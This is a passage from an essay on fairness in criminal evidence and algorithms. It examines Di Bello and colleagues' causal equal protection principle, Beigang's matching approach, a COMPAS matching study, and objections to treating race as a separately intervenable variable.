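American law would also be an obstacle, because an instruction to weigh testimony by race would face strict scrutiny. Courts are less strict about sex, but *Sex, Causation, and Algorithms* explains that constitutional law usually forbids using even sex as a proxy for another trait. It does allow some rules that track "real differences" between men and women. Race would be a proxy here for having an innocent reason to be in the neighbourhood, and the defence can prove that reason directly. A defendant of any race who lives on the same street as the burgled house can tell the jury so. This would correct much of the error without anyone mentioning race, and it would also protect white residents.

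### Footprints and descriptions

Di Bello and O'Neil's right seemed too broad because footprints in men's size 10 put only people with that shoe size at risk. The causal principle has a similar problem. Men have larger feet than women on average, so sex influences who matches the footprints.

Di Bello and colleagues answer that shoe size is downstream of guilt, because it became relevant only when the burglar left a print. They say the same of any trait that matters only because of what investigators learn about how the crime happened. They treat this kind of evidence, called match evidence, as diagnostic evidence. On this view, sex influences the verdict through guilt, so the formula excludes that influence.

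The same reasoning applies if a witness says that she saw a Black man leave the building. Race matters only because of what the witness saw at the scene. At the trial of the Vue brothers, by contrast, the customs supervisor's testimony used ethnicity to predict who smuggles opium, regardless of what had happened in their apartment. Asking only whether the jury considered race or ethnicity would not distinguish the two cases.

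The distinction is convincing, but it is less clear that the formula supports it. Guilt affects whether a defendant's shoes match the print, not the size of the defendant's feet, and innocent people can match the print too. Suppose that 10% of innocent male defendants and 1% of innocent female defendants match, and the court convicts a fifth of the innocent people who match. The risk of conviction is then 2% for an innocent man and 0.2% for an innocent woman. Setting Y to zero makes the defendant innocent but does not change the size of the actual burglar's feet, so the gap remains.

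Di Bello and colleagues reject the reply that the risks will even out because the next burglar may have small feet. Most burglars are men, they say, and their shoe sizes mostly fall within a certain range, so innocent people with those sizes will regularly run a higher risk.

Descriptions by race show when the risks even out. Suppose a town has 900 white men and 100 black men, and that after each crime the police question ten innocent men who fit the description. Each innocent black man has about a 10% chance of being questioned when the description is of a black man, and each innocent white man has about a 1.1% chance when it is of a white man. But if both groups commit crimes at the same rate, nine in ten culprits will be white, so over ten crimes innocent men of both races run about the same risk, 10%. If black men commit twice as many crimes per head, perhaps because of poverty, innocent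 black men run about twice the risk of innocent white men.

This higher risk comes from other people's guilt, which the formula does not set aside because it includes only the defendant's own. Allowing courts to use descriptions and footprints in such cases requires a further reason. One possible reason is that this evidence points to the person who committed this crime and would point away from the defendant if someone else's shoes had left the print, whereas a profile counts against him no matter who left it.

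### What follows for past acts

Di Bello and colleagues discuss childhood exposure to violence in more detail than earlier crimes, although their opening case involves both. When the principle is applied to past acts, the result depends on whether a person's group affects either what they did or whether anyone recorded it.

A defendant's group can affect their record even if it has no effect on their behaviour. Suppose 40% of innocent defendants of each race once committed a drug offence, but the police caught half of the black offenders and a quarter of the white ones. Then 20% of the innocent black defendants and 10% of the innocent white ones have a record. If a record raises the risk of conviction from 1% to 11%, the overall risk is 3% for innocent black defendants and 2% for innocent white ones. The whole difference comes from policing, so the court violates the principle. American marijuana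 arrests suggest that policing often affects records of minor drug crimes in this way. If witnesses could describe acts that never led to an arrest, as the federal rules allow for sexual offences, the evidence would depend less on whom the police caught, but it would help the prosecution against more innocent people.

For robbery or serious assault, records may reflect behaviour more closely, but the question remains why the behaviour differs. If segregation, poverty or violent surroundings made earlier crimes more common in a group, group membership still influences the verdict through those crimes, even though the defendant chose to commit them. Di Bello and colleagues count the race whose members choose lower incomes as wronged, so it seems they would have to reach the same conclusion about chosen crimes. This is a reason to doubt that part of their view, since many people would say that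 a man who chose to rob someone bears more responsibility for the consequences than a man who chose a lower income.

If race, sex and class affected neither the acts nor the records, evidence of past acts would raise no problem under the principle, however much extra risk it imposed on an innocent former burglar. That situation is rare, because sex alone is strongly associated with crime. If being male makes an earlier assault more likely, evidence of earlier assaults exposes innocent men to more risk than innocent women. Taken literally, the principle therefore counts against almost all past-acts evidence in cases of violence, to the benefit of men. Di Bello and colleagues call the choice of groups a policy decision, so they could leave men off the list where men are not disadvantaged. However, they include gender among their standard examples.

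Some past acts work as match evidence instead. If a burglar removes a window with an unusual tool, and the defendant removed a window with the same tool two years ago, the earlier crime matters because of what investigators found at the new scene. Using it would be acceptable by the same reasoning as for footprints. Rule 404(b) also permits past acts to prove identity.

### Comparing matched people

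Beigang (2023), in *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, responds to the same counterexamples but still compares error rates. He proposes to compare only people from each group who are alike in other respects. In his northern county, one could compare 40 young and 40 older members of the religion with 40 young and 40 older people outside it. The system flags the young people. In each group, 16 of the young people and 32 of the older people would not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 16 of 48, or 33%, for both.

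In his doctoral thesis, *Causal models and algorithmic fairness* (2023), Beigang argues that matching also resolves the conflict between equal error rates and equally reliable predictions. That conflict arises when base rates differ, and groups whose members are alike in every relevant respect should have the same base rate.

Honenberger, Ola and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility*, tried this on 8,732 COMPAS records from Broward County. In one test, they drew 1,000 pairs, each with one black and one white defendant of the same sex and age who had the same charge and number of prior convictions.

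| Gap between black and white defendants | All records | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 22.4 points | 8.4 points |
| False negative rate | 20.0 points | 5.5 points |
| Share of higher scorers who reoffended | 5.1 points | 2.6 points |

The gaps shrank but did not close, and black defendants still had the higher false positive rate in every set of records that Honenberger and colleagues built. They conclude that matching makes the finding of unfairness more robust, although the original figures may have overstated the unfairness. They also warn that matching can introduce biases of its own. Few black and white defendants were alike in all these respects, so the researchers used some records as many as seven times. The pairs also differed from the county's defendants as a whole, since people with more than one prior conviction made up 51% of all the records but only 20%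 of the matched ones.

A deeper problem is deciding which traits to match. In the full data, 57% of black defendants and 44% of white defendants had more than one prior conviction. Comparing people with the same number of priors removes the effect of that difference from the test. If unequal policing produced part of the difference, Honenberger and colleagues' 8-point gap leaves out some of the influence of race. Causal equal protection would require priors to vary with race to whatever extent race affects them, while age could stay fixed. Likewise, in a court that used low income as evidence, comparing people with equal incomes would hide the bias that Di Bello and colleagues want to expose. Choosing which traits to match therefore requires the same causal knowledge as their formula, or matching will remove too much or too little.

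Other researchers have combined statistical criteria with interventions more directly. A summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes causal versions of equalized odds, calibration and several other criteria. Each compares the outcomes the same person would have in different groups, instead of comparing different people.

### Is race something one can change on its own?

The do-operator relies on modularity, the assumption that one can set a single variable without changing the other mechanisms on the graph. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, deny that this holds for sex. They argue that many of the supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a hiring algorithm that doesn't know applicants' sex but learns to prefer people who studied mathematics.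 If part of being a man in our society is being steered towards mathematics, the algorithm is using sex after all, and an arrow from sex to mathematics wrongly presents them as separate.

*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) explains how the objection applies to race. If poverty or heavy policing is part of what race is, changing race also changes that part, so it is impossible to change race alone and trace the effects. The expression do[A=0] would then have no clear meaning.

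The philosopher Naftali Weinberger replies that a causal model can represent the signals of race, such as a name or a face, rather than race itself. For example, a researcher can change the name on a job application and keep everything else the same. This approach works well for studying jurors who are harsher to black defendants, because their bias responds to what they see. It doesn't help with a violent childhood, because a defendant whose name and face were different on the day of the trial would still have had the same childhood.

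Di Bello and colleagues offer what they call a brief sketch of an answer. They suggest representing race by the structure of the whole graph instead of by one variable. Let α stand for that structure. The requirement becomes

P(C=1 | do[Y=0]) under do[α=x] = P(C=1 | do[Y=0]) under do[α=x′]

An intervention would then replace one set of social arrangements with another. The new formula might change the hiring practices, housing and policing that people of a defendant's race face, rather than changing the defendant's race as the original formula does.

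This may rescue the verdict about violent childhoods, but the principle could lose one of its main successes. Beigang's example seemed fair because changing a person's religion would not change their age. But changing the social arrangements could change the ages in the group, if different patterns of migration would have brought older members of the religion to the county. The age-based system might then be unfair to the group under the revised formula. Di Bello and colleagues would have to say which arrangements belong to a group and which only happen to accompany it, but they leave these details for another paper.

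Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument weakens the formula more than the conclusion. If poverty is part of what constitutes race, a court that uses poverty as evidence is using something even closer to race than Di Bello and colleagues supposed. But the argument also makes it harder to separate out the influence of race that runs through guilt, because doing so requires treating a person's race, circumstances and crime as distinct links in a causal chain.

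### Who draws the graph?

Even someone who accepts race as a cause has to know which factors affect which others. Jessica Hullman (2023), in *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML*, discusses a talk by the computer scientist Zachary Lipton about the growing use of causal methods in machine learning, and her title calls the difficulty a "ridiculously hard social science problem". For past acts, one would have to find out how much race affects who commits each kind of crime, whom the police catch, and what prosecutors do with the records.

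These estimates also determine the size of any correction. In the segregation example, the court discounted sightings because three times as many innocent black defendants as white ones had been near the scene. If the true ratio were two to one and the court kept the same discount, innocent white defendants would have the higher risk (1.9% against 1.6%). A judge would need a separate figure for each neighbourhood and type of crime, and each side could call experts to dispute it.

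An auditor can check classification parity without any theory of society, but needs a causal graph to check causal equal protection. Direct bias is an exception because researchers can test for it by experiment. They can give mock jurors the same case with a black or a white defendant and compare the conviction rates, without knowing how race affects incomes, childhoods or criminal records.
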